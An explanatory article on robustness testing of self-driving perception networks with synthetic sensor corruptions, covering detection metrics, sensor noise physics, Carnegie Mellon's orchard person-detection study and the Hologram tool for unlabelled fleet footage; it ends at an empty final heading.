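# Adding Noise to Sensor Data to Test and Train Driving Perception

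## How sensor noise is imitated and how a missed detection is measured

Engineers add noise to sensor data to test and train the software that a self-driving car uses to recognise its surroundings. To test the software, they degrade copies of recorded camera images or lidar scans and run it on the copies. Each copy still shows the same street and pedestrians as the original, so if the software detects a pedestrian in the original but not in the copy, the degradation caused the miss. Engineers can also add the copies to the software's training data.

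The perception network is a neural network that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects or a labelled scene. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a test. Testers call the network the system under test, the defect they deliberately add to the sensor data a corruption, and the strength of that defect its severity. The practice of feeding a program many altered inputs and looking for wrong behaviour comes from older work in software testing, where it is called fuzzing.

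### From light to a list of objects

During an exposure, photons strike each pixel of the camera's sensor and free electrons there. Circuits turn the collected charge into a voltage and amplify it, and a converter rounds the voltage to a whole number. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) sets out this chain for CMOS sensors, the dominant type in phones and consumer cameras, with converters of 10 or 14 bits. Fourteen bits give whole numbers from 0 to 16,383. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, write the conversion as

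y = g x + b + ε

where x is the number of electrons in the pixel, g the gain (how many steps of the output one electron is worth), b the black level (a fixed offset) and ε the noise of the readout circuits. The values y make up the raw image. An image signal processor then fills in the colours, usually smooths and brightens the picture, and compresses it. Labelled collections of raw images are few and small, so most corruption tools start from the processed picture.

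The perception network takes in the picture and outputs boxes, each with a class, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The engineer sets a confidence threshold, and the system reports the boxes that score above it and drops the rest.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Judging the network's output requires labels, which are human or machine annotations of what is in the frame and where. An evaluation program compares each reported box with the labelled boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6.

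The box counts as a correct detection only if its IoU meets the evaluator's threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it is a true positive. At 0.75, it is a false positive, or false alarm, and the pedestrian also becomes a false negative, or missed detection, because no acceptable box covers them. Precision and recall summarise these counts. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) defines precision as the share of reported boxes that are right and recall as the share of real objects that the network found.

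Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but also raises more false alarms. For example, in a frame with four pedestrians, a network might produce three correct boxes, with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30, and two false ones, with scores of 0.40 (a signpost, say) and 0.10. It produces no box for the fourth pedestrian, so changing the threshold can't recover that detection. With the threshold at 0.5, the system reports two boxes, both correct, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. At 0.25, it reports four boxes, three of them correct, so precision and recall are both 75%.

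Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the average precision (AP) (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, 2018). For the frame above, AP is about 0.69. The usual single score for a detector, mean average precision (mAP), averages this area over object classes. The most common version comes from COCO, a large set of labelled everyday photographs. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes how it ranks the boxes of each class by confidence, matches each in turn to a labelled object if the IoU is high enough, records the precision at each level of recall, and averages over classes, recall levels and minimum IoU values. A copy of the COCO evaluation code on Hugging Face lists ten minimum IoU values, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and 101 recall levels. Some papers call the result AP rather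 than mAP, and some multiply it by 100.

AP can hide a missed detection, which is what a safety engineer most wants to know about. If a slight blur lowers the second pedestrian's score in the example from 0.85 to 0.35, the system reports only one of the four pedestrians at the working threshold of 0.5, instead of two, so recall halves. AP falls only from 0.69 to about 0.63, because the pedestrian's box still counts further down the ranking. Lowering the threshold below 0.35 would recover the pedestrian but also let in the signpost, which scored 0.40. If the blur had lowered the pedestrian's score only to 0.55, the system would still have reported the pedestrian, but as a weak detection, which is an object reported with much less confidence after a small corruption.

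### Formulas for the common corruptions

The simplest corruption adds an independent random number to every pixel:

I′ = I + n, with n drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and spread σ

The spread σ is the same for all pixels, bright or dark, and a larger σ means a higher severity.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Mathematicians call the operation convolution:

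I′(x) = Σ k(u) I(x − u), summed over all offsets u

The kernel k is a table of weights that add up to 1. A 3 by 3 kernel of equal weights turns one white pixel (value 255) on a black background into a patch of nine pixels, each with a value of about 28. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) catalogues the variants: a disc-shaped kernel imitates an out-of-focus lens, a bell-shaped one gives Gaussian blur, and a bigger kernel gives a stronger effect. The same kernel degrades the image of a distant pedestrian six pixels wide more than that of a nearby one sixty pixels wide.

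Haze takes away part of the light that an object sends towards the camera and adds scattered light from the air in between. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical formula:

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−β d)

Here J is the clean pixel, A the brightness of the scattered light, d the distance to the object, and t the fraction of the object's light that gets through. β sets how thick the haze is. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, test on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with synthetic fog at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre.

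At β = 0.02, t is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, for an object 20 metres away, and exp(−1.6), or about 0.20, for one 80 metres away. If a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 50) stands in front of a wall (brightness 150), the two differ by 100 in clear air. In haze with scattered light at 200, they have brightnesses of about 99 and 166 at 20 metres, a difference of 67. At 80 metres the values are about 170 and 190, so the network has a difference of only 20 with which to distinguish the pedestrian from the wall.

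A uniform haze filter cannot give a near and a distant pedestrian the right contrast in the same picture. *DeepCert* (2021) describes such a filter, which blends one haze colour equally into the whole image, and notes that realistic haze needs a more complex treatment. A blend of 33% leaves both pedestrians with a contrast of 67, which is right for the near one but far too high for the distant one. A blend of 80% leaves both with 20, which makes the near pedestrian harder to find than in real haze. This is why Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, used stereo image data for their haze and defocus.

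Defocus depends on distance too. For a simple lens of focal length f and aperture number N, focused at distance d₀, a point at distance d spreads into a disc on the sensor with a diameter of roughly

c = (f² / N) · |1/d − 1/d₀|

The blur disc has zero size at the focal plane. It grows steeply for objects closer to the camera, and for objects farther away it grows towards a maximum size. Kar and colleagues approximate this effect by splitting the scene into layers by depth, blurring each layer according to its distance from the region in focus, and blending the layers back together.

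A lidar scan is a point cloud, a set of points that each carry three coordinates and the strength of the reflected light. The basic corruption is a random error in range. If the laser beam points in direction u and the true distance is r, the altered point is

p′ = (r + ε) u

with ε drawn from a narrow distribution around zero. Manufacturers' manuals suggest how narrow. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, cite a stated range accuracy of three centimetres for one sensor, the Ouster OS2, and five centimetres for another, the Velodyne HDL-64E. Their own version shifts the coordinates of points by at most two centimetres instead of moving them strictly along the beam. They also delete one point in 10,000 at random, which takes ten to twelve points out of a typical scan.

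### The standard suite of fifteen corruptions

Most researchers do not choose these recipes one by one. They take a ready-made set from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who applied it to the photograph collection ImageNet and named the outcome ImageNet-C. It has fifteen corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (stray bright or dark pixels, as from bit errors)
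- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 alterations comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every picture. All of them require only the picture as input. The fog, for instance, is a random cloud texture generated by the diamond-square algorithm, and it covers near and far objects alike.

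Michaelis and colleagues adapted the suite to object detectors and street scenes. Their summary score, mean performance under corruption (mPC), is the plain average of the detector's score P over all fifteen corruptions c and five severities s. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

mPC = (1/15) Σ (1/5) Σ P(c, s), and rPC = mPC / P(clean)

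A detector that scores 40 on clean images and averages 20 on corrupted ones has a relative performance under corruption (rPC) of 50%. The average gives equal weight to every corruption type, such as frosted glass and fog, and to every severity level from 1 to 5, regardless of how likely a car is to encounter each.

The severity numbers have no physical unit, and different groups set them differently. Lambertenghi and colleagues raised each corruption until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five even steps. Kar and colleagues used a standard measure of image similarity to tune their levels, so that the altered images differed from the originals about as much as those in ImageNet-C do. *SwordBench* (2026), which still uses the suite, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption at that level often hides the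 object completely. Severity 3 in one tool may therefore not match severity 3 in another, whereas a haze of 0.02 per metre is the same in any tool.

### Why fixed Gaussian noise is only an approximation

The spread of the noise in a real sensor depends on the light, so adding noise with the same spread to a bright sky and a dark doorway is unrealistic. Photons arrive at random moments, so two identical exposures of a scene collect slightly different numbers of them. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and engineers call the resulting fluctuation shot noise. Even a perfect sensor could not avoid it, as *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out. The readout circuits add read noise, which stays roughly constant whatever the light.

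Variances of independent noise sources add up. For a signal of S electrons and a read noise of R electrons the total spread is therefore

σ = √(S + R²)

*Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) uses a variance formula of the same form, with a photon term proportional to the signal and a constant term for the readout and the converter. The values below assume a read noise of 2 electrons.

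| Signal (electrons) | Spread (electrons) | Spread as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 71% |
| 100 | 10.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If an engineer sets the fixed spread to 10 electrons, which is right for the middle row, the added noise is ten times too weak in the bright parts of the image and more than three times too strong in the deepest shadow. Real noise is largest relative to the signal in dark areas, where a pedestrian at night tends to be.

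The two-part formula is also an approximation. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* found that measured read noise produces large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, and used a distribution with longer tails instead. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) adds one term for banding (a random error shared by all pixels in a row) and another for rounding in the converter. After the image signal processor smooths and brightens the picture, the noise in neighbouring pixels is no longer independent.

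Pais and colleagues tested how well a detector finds people in the dark. They used AODRaw, a set of raw photographs that includes traffic scenes in rain, fog and low light, and the best-performing detector from the dataset's developers. On the real images, the detector's scores hardly changed with the brightness of the person. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 labelled persons averaged below 100 electrons, so the real data contained too few dark cases to show a failure. The researchers then took 500 well-lit persons and darkened each to a series of exact light levels by converting the image to electron counts, thinning them, and converting back. On these darkened images, the mAP fell from about 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found nobody. These results apply to a camera that does not raise its gain to compensate for low light.

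To check the darkened images against real ones, the researchers paired well-lit people with truly dark ones of similar size and darkened the first group to match the second. They also tried a naive method that only divides every pixel value. Dividing a signal of 10,000 electrons by 100 also divides its noise by 100, which leaves a spread of 1 electron where a real camera would have about 10 (see the table above), so the image has far too little noise. The detector's mAP matched its mAP on real dark images within the error bars only with the noise-aware method. The error bars are based on three runs, so they rule out a large gap but not a small one. At the strictest overlap requirements, the results of both methods differed from those on real images, perhaps because annotators draw less accurate boxes on dark photographs. Four of the six researchers also work at Dotphoton, a Swiss company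 that co-funded the first author's doctorate.

### From pixel filters to real bad weather

Methods of imitating sensor noise differ in fidelity, meaning how closely the altered or simulated data match real data in the respects that matter to the system under test. They also differ in the input they need, and much of the effort goes into obtaining that input.

| Level | Input it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
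| Pixel filter | The image alone | Uniform haze in *DeepCert* |
| Depth-aware filter | The image and a distance for every pixel | Fog and defocus by Kar and colleagues |
| Physical sensor model | A raw image and the sensor's gain, black level and read noise | Low light by Pais and colleagues |
| Full scene simulator | Three-dimensional objects, materials, light sources and traffic, plus a sensor model | Computer-generated streets |
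| Real recording | A car on the road in actual fog, rain or darkness, and people to label the frames | The dark images in AODRaw |

Moving from the first level to the second adds little computing time. Kar and colleagues needed 0.54 seconds on one graphics processor to apply ordinary defocus blur to 128 small images, and 0.87 seconds to apply the depth-aware kind. Distances are harder to obtain, since an ordinary photograph doesn't record them. A second neural network can estimate them from the single image, and the loss of accuracy seems tolerable. On 1,280 corrupted images, the errors that a perception network made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with those it made with true depth. The same group also compared their defocus with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial tool that often needs manual work, and found a correlation of 0.80 over 200 images. They compared two synthetic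 blurs because labelled real data were too scarce, so the result is little evidence of how either compares with a real lens on a road.

Fidelity does not rise steadily down the table, because a simulator can reproduce a street's geometry exactly and still render pixels that are too clean. Pais and colleagues remark that most computer-graphics and generative methods do not fully account for the noise of CMOS sensors. The resulting difference in a perception network's behaviour between simulated and real data is called the reality gap. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan argue in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* that this gap weakens conclusions from simulated worlds, but they add that human labelling of real data is so expensive that hand-made test sets tend to stay small.

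Filters also act one at a time, whereas defects in a real camera are linked. Drenkow (2026), in *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, gives the example of too much or too little exposure, which can bring low contrast, a shallow depth of field and extra noise together. Real recordings contain such combinations, but Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, notes that nobody controls real weather, that several effects often occur at once, and that the recordings rarely include a measured severity. A foggy recording also lacks a matching clear-air version with every pedestrian in the same place, which an artificial corruption provides. The *Haze Simulation Module* documentation for the test toolkit NRTK recommends its simple haze filter for early screening, before heavier analysis.

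### Three kinds of model and two uses of noise

Papers in this field use the word "model" for three things: the perception network, the noise model and the simulator. The noise model is the recipe or physical simulation that produces corrupted data; σ, β and the electron formula all belong to noise models. The simulator is a program that generates a whole scene, and it usually contains a noise model to imitate the sensor. Using the full names avoids confusion.

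A noise model can be used for training or validation. A training noise model makes data that the perception network learns from. *Rawgment* (2022), for example, changes raw images for training and accounts for the noise each image already contains, so that the total noise is correct. It uses only normal distributions because the sum of two independent normal errors is also normal. Aher used images with twelve kinds of artificial defect to train a network that monitors camera health. A validation noise model helps judge whether a finished perception network is good enough. Pais and colleagues used darkened images for this purpose.

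Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" to mean checks during development. Michaelis and colleagues set aside four additional corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for validation in this sense and keep the standard fifteen for the final test. In vehicle engineering, "validation" means judging the finished product, so the fifteen would be the validation noise model.

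The same corruption formula can be used for both testing and training. Kar and colleagues test with all twenty of their corruptions and train with three of the types: depth of field, camera motion and lighting. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on their fifteen corruptions, and to state it openly if they do.

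## The Carnegie Mellon study of person detectors under blur and haze

In August 2018, Pezzementi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) presented a robustness test for software that finds people in camera images, the year before Hendrycks and Dietterich published their suite of fifteen corruptions. They degraded images of people with blur, haze and other defects and ran several leading detectors of the time on the results. In some cases, performance collapsed after a change that a human viewer could barely see.

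The detectors date from about 2016, so the study provides little evidence of how often a current network would fail. Its method of measuring failures still applies because it does not depend on the network.

### From faulty messages to degraded images

NREC had tested robots with bad input for years before it turned to images. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, describes an earlier tool called Automated Stress Testing of Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA). ASTAA altered messages on a vehicle's internal network while the vehicle was running, and a separate monitor checked whether the vehicle broke a safety rule. Such tests exposed programs that mishandled infinite numbers, clocks that ran backwards and image arrays smaller than expected. In one case, an angle of "infinity" made a robot's joint keep spinning.

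A perception network rarely fails so visibly. If it misses a person in a blurred photograph, it still returns a list of objects in the usual format, with no sign that anyone is missing. Koopman also points out that a trained network has no written requirements to test it against. Testers therefore depend on labelled images.

Koopman argues for testing on degraded recordings partly because finding failures on the road takes so much driving. He estimates that if a vehicle should have no more than one critical mishap per 100 million miles, its developers need to test it for about a billion miles, or roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world. Test tracks and simulators are safer, but they cover only situations that somebody has thought of. A degraded recording still contains whatever situations the camera recorded, and a program can produce thousands of these recordings overnight.

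### People among fruit trees

The test images came from farms. NREC had already built a group of self-driving tractors that covered more than 2,400 kilometres in a citrus orchard. According to NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, a key limit on that system was its difficulty in detecting people partly hidden by branches or lying on the ground. Lidar alone could not solve this because it can't distinguish a person from some plants that a tractor should drive over.

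Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, describe the dataset the group recorded in response. Between 2013 and 2015 they filmed people in apple and orange orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck. The people stood, crouched, walked, lay on the ground or fell into view, often behind leaves or weeds. Two cameras, 20 centimetres apart at the front of the vehicle's roof, took 7.5 pairs of images a second at 720 by 480 pixels. Trained annotators employed by the group drew the boxes.

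The benchmark has about 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 sampled images without anyone in them. Of these, 48,370 are for training, 23,577 for tuning and 23,950 for the final test. The group also filmed at night but left those videos out, so the benchmark covers only daytime conditions.

The dataset paper compares four detectors:

- MS-CNN looks for people at several scales, using image features of different resolutions.
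- RPN+BF has a neural network propose candidate boxes and a large set of decision trees score them.
- DetectNet was a general-purpose detector available from Nvidia.
- MFC, the group's own network, takes in more of the surroundings of each candidate.

MS-CNN and RPN+BF had done well on images of city streets, but their success did not carry over directly to the orchards. MFC detected people substantially better there, particularly those who appeared small. The most striking figure in the 2018 robustness study also comes from MS-CNN.

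If detectors from the city lost much of their lead in the orchard, results from the orchard may not hold in the city either. The tractors were slow, the image resolution was low even for the time, and foliage filled most of the background. The study is good evidence that a competent detector can fail under mild blur or haze, but a carmaker can't use it to estimate how often its own detector will fail.

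### Scoring a detector by its false alarms

NREC ranks detectors on the dataset by average detection rate, which is the share of labelled people a detector finds, averaged over nine false alarm rates and five minimum IoU values. The false alarm rates range from one per 1,000 images to one per ten, and the IoU values range from 0.3 to 0.7. The evaluation program sets the detector's confidence threshold to produce each false alarm rate.

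Using a range of IoU values addresses a problem from the group's first orchard study, *People in the weeds*. In that study, Tabor, Pezzementi and colleagues found that the choice of minimum IoU strongly affected measured performance, because textured backgrounds and branches make it hard to place a box exactly. With a permissive minimum, three quite different detectors scored about the same.

The same difficulty affects robustness tests. A corruption that shifts a box only slightly can make a correct detection count as a miss, even though the detector still places the person in roughly the right position. A tester who wants to know whether the car would have braked needs to separate these cases from those where the person's score falls sharply.

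Pezzementi and colleagues also measured how many false alarms per image an engineer would have to accept to detect a given person, rather than fixing the false alarm rate and counting the people found. They set the threshold at the detector's confidence in that person and read off the average number of false alarms per image. They did this for the original image and again for the degraded copy.

The false alarm rate is easier to interpret than the raw confidence score. A drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 may be harmless if the detector rarely scores false boxes above 0.5, but serious if it scores many of them at 0.7. Each network also learns its own confidence scale, so scores are hard to compare between detectors, while false alarms per image can be compared directly.

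### Haze and defocus from two cameras

Some of the corruptions in the study need only the image. In his slides, Koopman shows NREC's experiments with Gaussian blur and synthetic equipment faults, and notes that defocus and haze cause similarly significant problems. The 2018 study introduced versions of haze and defocus that also use the distance to each part of the scene. The researchers call corruptions "mutations", and they call these versions "contextual" mutations.

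The distances came from the pair of cameras. Each camera records the same person at a slightly different horizontal position, and the shift between the two positions gives the distance:

d = f B / s

B is the distance between the cameras (0.2 metres), f the focal length in pixels and s the shift in pixels. With an assumed focal length of 500 pixels, a person 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and a person 50 metres away by only 2. An error of half a pixel changes the first distance by about half a metre, but it can put the second person anywhere from 40 to 67 metres away. In a haze of β = 0.02 per metre, the estimated share of that person's light that gets through could then be anywhere from 26% to 45%, when the correct figure is 37%. Stereo depth therefore works well near the vehicle but poorly at long range, where haze matters most.

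A program that has the distance to each pixel can apply the haze formula from the previous section separately to the person and the background, which a uniform filter like the one in *DeepCert* cannot do. The table compares the two approaches for a person 20 metres away, with β = 0.02, scattered light of brightness 200 and a background of brightness 150. The uniform filter's density is correct for the person.

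| Person and backdrop | Difference in clear air | With depth-aware haze | With uniform haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat (50), tree at 25 m | 100 | 70 | 67 |
| Dark coat (50), hillside at 200 m | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Pale jacket (190), tree at 25 m | 40 | 24 | 27 |
| Pale jacket (190), hillside at 200 m | 40 | 6 | 27 |

The uniform filter is nearly right when a tree stands just behind the person, but not when the background is a distant hillside, which haze turns almost white. The dark coat then stands out as clearly as it did in clear air, so the uniform filter makes the test too hard. The pale jacket nearly vanishes, but the uniform filter leaves it with more than four times the contrast it should have, so a detector could pass the uniform test and still miss the person wearing it.

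Depth affects defocus differently. By the lens formula in the previous section, a camera focused at 10 metres gives a person at 5 metres a blur disc twice as wide as that of a person at 20 metres. But the nearer person also appears four times as tall, so the far person's blur is twice as large relative to their height. A uniform Gaussian blur spreads both people by the same number of pixels, which makes the far person's blur four times as large relative to their height. Uniform blur therefore exaggerates the difference between them when the focus is at 10 metres. With the focus at 6 metres, it would understate the difference, because a real lens would make the far person's blur 14 times as large relative to their height.

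### Predicting the depth-aware results from the cheap ones

Many recordings come from a single camera and include no distances, so it would help if a plain filter led to the same test results as a depth-aware one. Pezzementi and colleagues found that testers can predict robustness to depth-aware corruptions without depth data, but only in some cases.

The contrast figures in the table above suggest that uniform haze should best predict the effect of depth-aware haze when the person and the background are at similar distances, because the two kinds of haze are then nearly alike. Orchards often meet this condition because foliage stands directly behind people, and the group tilted its cameras down until the top edge of the picture lay near the horizon, which kept out most of the sky. A road with a long view ahead meets this condition less often, so agreement between uniform and depth-aware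 haze in an orchard would be weak evidence for agreement on a motorway. This reasoning considers only the optics, though, and a network may also be affected by changes in texture or colour that the contrast figures leave out.

Whether uniform blur is an adequate test also depends on what the tester wants to predict. If detector A keeps more of its performance than detector B under both uniform blur and depth-aware defocus, uniform blur is enough for choosing between them. But it may still produce the wrong failures. Under uniform blur, a detector might miss a distant worker whom the lens would have kept in focus and find a near one whom the lens would have blurred. An engineer collecting failures to study or add to the training data needs a test that also gets these individual cases right.

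When the simpler test does not predict the result, testers need to know the distances to objects in the scene. A second camera can provide these for new recordings. Kar and colleagues later showed that, for old recordings, a neural network can estimate them from a single image well enough for most purposes.

### Three to five orders of magnitude

The study's best-known figure shows people whom MS-CNN found much harder to detect after moderate blur or haze. Each picture shows the labelled box and the detector's boxes before and after the change, with a confidence score for each detection. It also gives the false alarm rate that an engineer would have to accept to report a box with that score. Pezzementi and colleagues found that this rate rose by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000 for every person in the figure.

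The table uses a hypothetical detector to show how such a rise would affect a working vehicle. The last column assumes 7.5 images per second, the frame rate of the orchard cameras.

| Confidence threshold | False alarms per image | False alarms over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | one every 22 minutes |
| 0.80 | 0.001 | one every 2 minutes |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | one every 1.3 seconds |
| 0.10 | 1 | 7.5 a second |
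| 0.02 | 10 | 75 a second |

Suppose a worker in the row ahead scores 0.80 in the original image. With the threshold at 0.80, the tractor detects the worker but also stops for a false detection about once every two minutes, which is perhaps tolerable at low speed. A light haze then lowers the worker's score to 0.10, and the tractor misses the worker unless the engineer lowers the threshold to match. At a threshold of 0.10, false detections rise by three orders of magnitude to 7.5 a second, so the tractor can't move at all. If the score had instead fallen from 0.95 to 0.02, lowering the threshold to match would have raised the false detection rate by five orders of magnitude.

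No threshold between the two helps. At 0.30, the tractor still misses the worker and already stops every 1.3 seconds. Lowering the threshold a little recovers a weak detection. After a rise of three orders of magnitude, however, the detection is lost, because the detector ranks the worker below so many patches of leaves and shadow that its confidence score no longer helps to tell them apart.

With 23,950 test images, the lowest measurable false alarm rate above zero is one in 23,950, or about 0.00004 per image. A rise of five orders of magnitude from there ends at about four false alarms per image. For the most extreme people in the figure, the rate must therefore have started near the lowest measurable value and become hopelessly high.

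The researchers chose these pictures because they show the largest changes for MS-CNN. They don't show the average change, which could look small. If a detector finds 900 of 1,000 people in the original images and misses ten of them in haze, its detection rate falls from 90% to 89%. Most engineers would accept that loss without investigating, even if detecting each of those ten people again would mean accepting thousands of false alarms. The figure shows that such people exist, but estimating how many there are would require the whole distribution of score changes.

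### Whether the filters are realistic enough

A real camera in real haze would not produce these images. Depth-aware filters get the distances roughly right, but they alter a finished picture that already contains noise from the original exposure. An out-of-focus lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the noise stays sharp, whereas a filter blurs the noise along with the scene. Averaging over a 3 by 3 patch cuts the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to a third, so the filtered image is less noisy than a truly defocused one. The haze formula also reduces noise. Where it lets 67% of the object's light through, it scales the noise down to 67% as well, although the scattered light in real haze would add shot noise of its own.

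The researchers answered part of the objection by building the depth-aware versions. Koopman answered it more generally when he announced the paper, saying that simple degradations that need little computation are enough to expose catastrophic brittleness, without an adversarial attack. In an adversarial attack, someone computes a tiny change to the pixels to fool a particular network. His slides include a well-known example in which such a change stops a network from recognising a bus. Carmakers could reasonably treat this as a security problem, since the pattern would hardly occur by chance. Blur and haze occur without an attacker, and the filters that imitate them require no knowledge of the network's weights.

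This answer is convincing if the purpose is to find faults. A detector that loses a clearly visible person after a barely perceptible change has a weakness, even if the change doesn't match a real lens pixel by pixel. The filters are much less suitable for estimating how often a vehicle will miss people in fog, because the errors in noise and distance could make the test either too hard or too easy, and only recordings from real bad weather can show by how much.

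Koopman's slides give another reason to be cautious about averages. They show a detector missing one person in front of a dark vehicle and another next to a light pole. Such failures depend on the surroundings, so the same person may be easy to detect a few steps further on. A corruption that slightly reduces contrast will cause the detector to miss some people in these difficult surroundings without affecting its detection of everyone else. This is consistent with the 2018 figure, where small changes to the image had very large effects on the detection of particular people.

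The group published a longer treatment, *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021), in the journal *Field Robotics*. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes a program by other researchers that applies the same idea, chaining several alterations together to search for failures in YOLOv3, a widely used detector. The program changes a random selection of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, applies smoothing or sharpening filters, mirrors the picture and shifts it by up to two pixels. If the result fails an acceptance test, the program tries again, and it discards the picture after repeated failed attempts. Because mirroring is not a sensor defect, the search also covers inconsistencies unrelated to weather or lenses. The researchers then retrained the detector on the failures they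 found.

All of these tests need labels to measure missed detections, and the orchard benchmark needed trained annotators to label tens of thousands of images. A vehicle fleet records far more than anyone can label. By October 2018, Koopman was presenting Hologram, a commercial tool for testing networks on fleet recordings.

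## Testing on unlabelled fleet footage

Hologram works without labels, so the tester needs another way to decide that an output is wrong. Software engineers call such a method an oracle. Hologram's oracle compares the same network's outputs on the original frames and on slightly altered copies. If the network detects an object in the original frame but misses it in the altered copy, the program flags the frame for a person to check.

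### What it costs to label an hour of driving

In slides from 2020, NVIDIA estimates that 50 test cars driving six hours a day produce 1.6 petabytes of data daily, or more than five terabytes per car per hour of driving. The slides also list a labelling workforce of over 1,000 people and the task of finding the useful 10% of billions of frames.

Labelling one hour of driving is usually said to take 800 human hours. The engineering-software company Ansys (2020), which sold Hologram under its own brand, repeats the figure in its magazine without a source. MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*, a reprint of an EE Times article, traces it to an IEEE Spectrum quote from Carol Reiley, co-founder and president of the self-driving start-up Drive.ai. Her statement dates from 2019 at the latest and describes people drawing boxes by hand. Drive.ai was developing software to take over part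 of that work, so it had an interest in a high figure.

The figure is plausible for simple boxes. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so 800 hours allows about 27 seconds per frame. More detailed labels take much longer. Woodlief and colleagues cite an average of more than 90 minutes per image for a driving benchmark in which annotators assign every pixel to a class. At 90 minutes per image, 800 hours would cover 533 images, or about 18 seconds of video. An estimate of labelling time should therefore state the frame rate, the number of cameras and the type of label.

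At 800 hours of labelling per hour of footage, the fleet in NVIDIA's slides would need 240,000 hours for each day of driving, which is a day's work for 30,000 people. If software did 95% of the work, the fleet would still need 1,500 people, so labels would be cheaper but labelling everything would still be impractical. Using software to label footage also adds a risk to testing. If it misses the same pedestrian as the system under test, and no person notices, there is no labelled box for that pedestrian and the evaluation program doesn't count the miss.

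### Two runs over the same footage

Koopman and Michael Wagner, both from Carnegie Mellon, founded Edge Case Research in 2014. In its early work, described in TribLive's *Pittsburgh tech firm searches for bugs in self-driving software*, the company tested vehicle software with faulty input, much as ASTAA had. It conceived Hologram in 2018, the year of the orchard study.

The first plans for Hologram called for more complex changes than blur. IoT Evolution World's *Edge Case Research and Kaarta Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a program that would create millions of test cases from one street by varying the lighting, the weather and the positions of cars and pedestrians in recorded scenes. The version that Ansys sold as SCADE Vision makes much simpler changes.

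The program first runs the perception network on the raw video and stores the detections. It then blurs or sharpens the frames, keeping the objects recognisable to a person, and runs the network again. Finally, it compares the two sets of detections frame by frame. Small differences are normal, so the program ignores them. It reports a larger disturbance as a weak detection and a lost object as a false negative.

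How large a disturbance must be to count isn't public. Koopman calls the algorithms that pick out the important anomalies the product's "secret sauces".

The analyst sees the recording as a bar chart over time, with grey for ordinary detections, orange for weak ones and red for misses. The chart includes frames before and after each event, which helps with objects that look fine in any single frame. For example, the box around a car may flicker orange for a few frames as the car enters the scene, then turn steady green. Someone watching only the later frames wouldn't see the weak early detections.

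The analyst then looks for causes. Ansys describes a stop sign that the network repeatedly detects weakly, loses and finds again. The cause might be glare, low contrast or a busy background such as leaves. The analyst tags each flagged object with the suspected cause to see whether the same cause keeps recurring. The program can also search the unlabelled recordings for similar objects, such as other stop signs in front of trees, to check whether the network detects them consistently. Ansys recommends the tags for analyses under SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), a framework for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation.

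This process reduces petabytes of video to a small set of frames that people can review. Ansys claims it finds faults 30 times faster than manual analysis, but doesn't identify the dataset or network, or report what share of the flags were real faults.

### The company after Hologram

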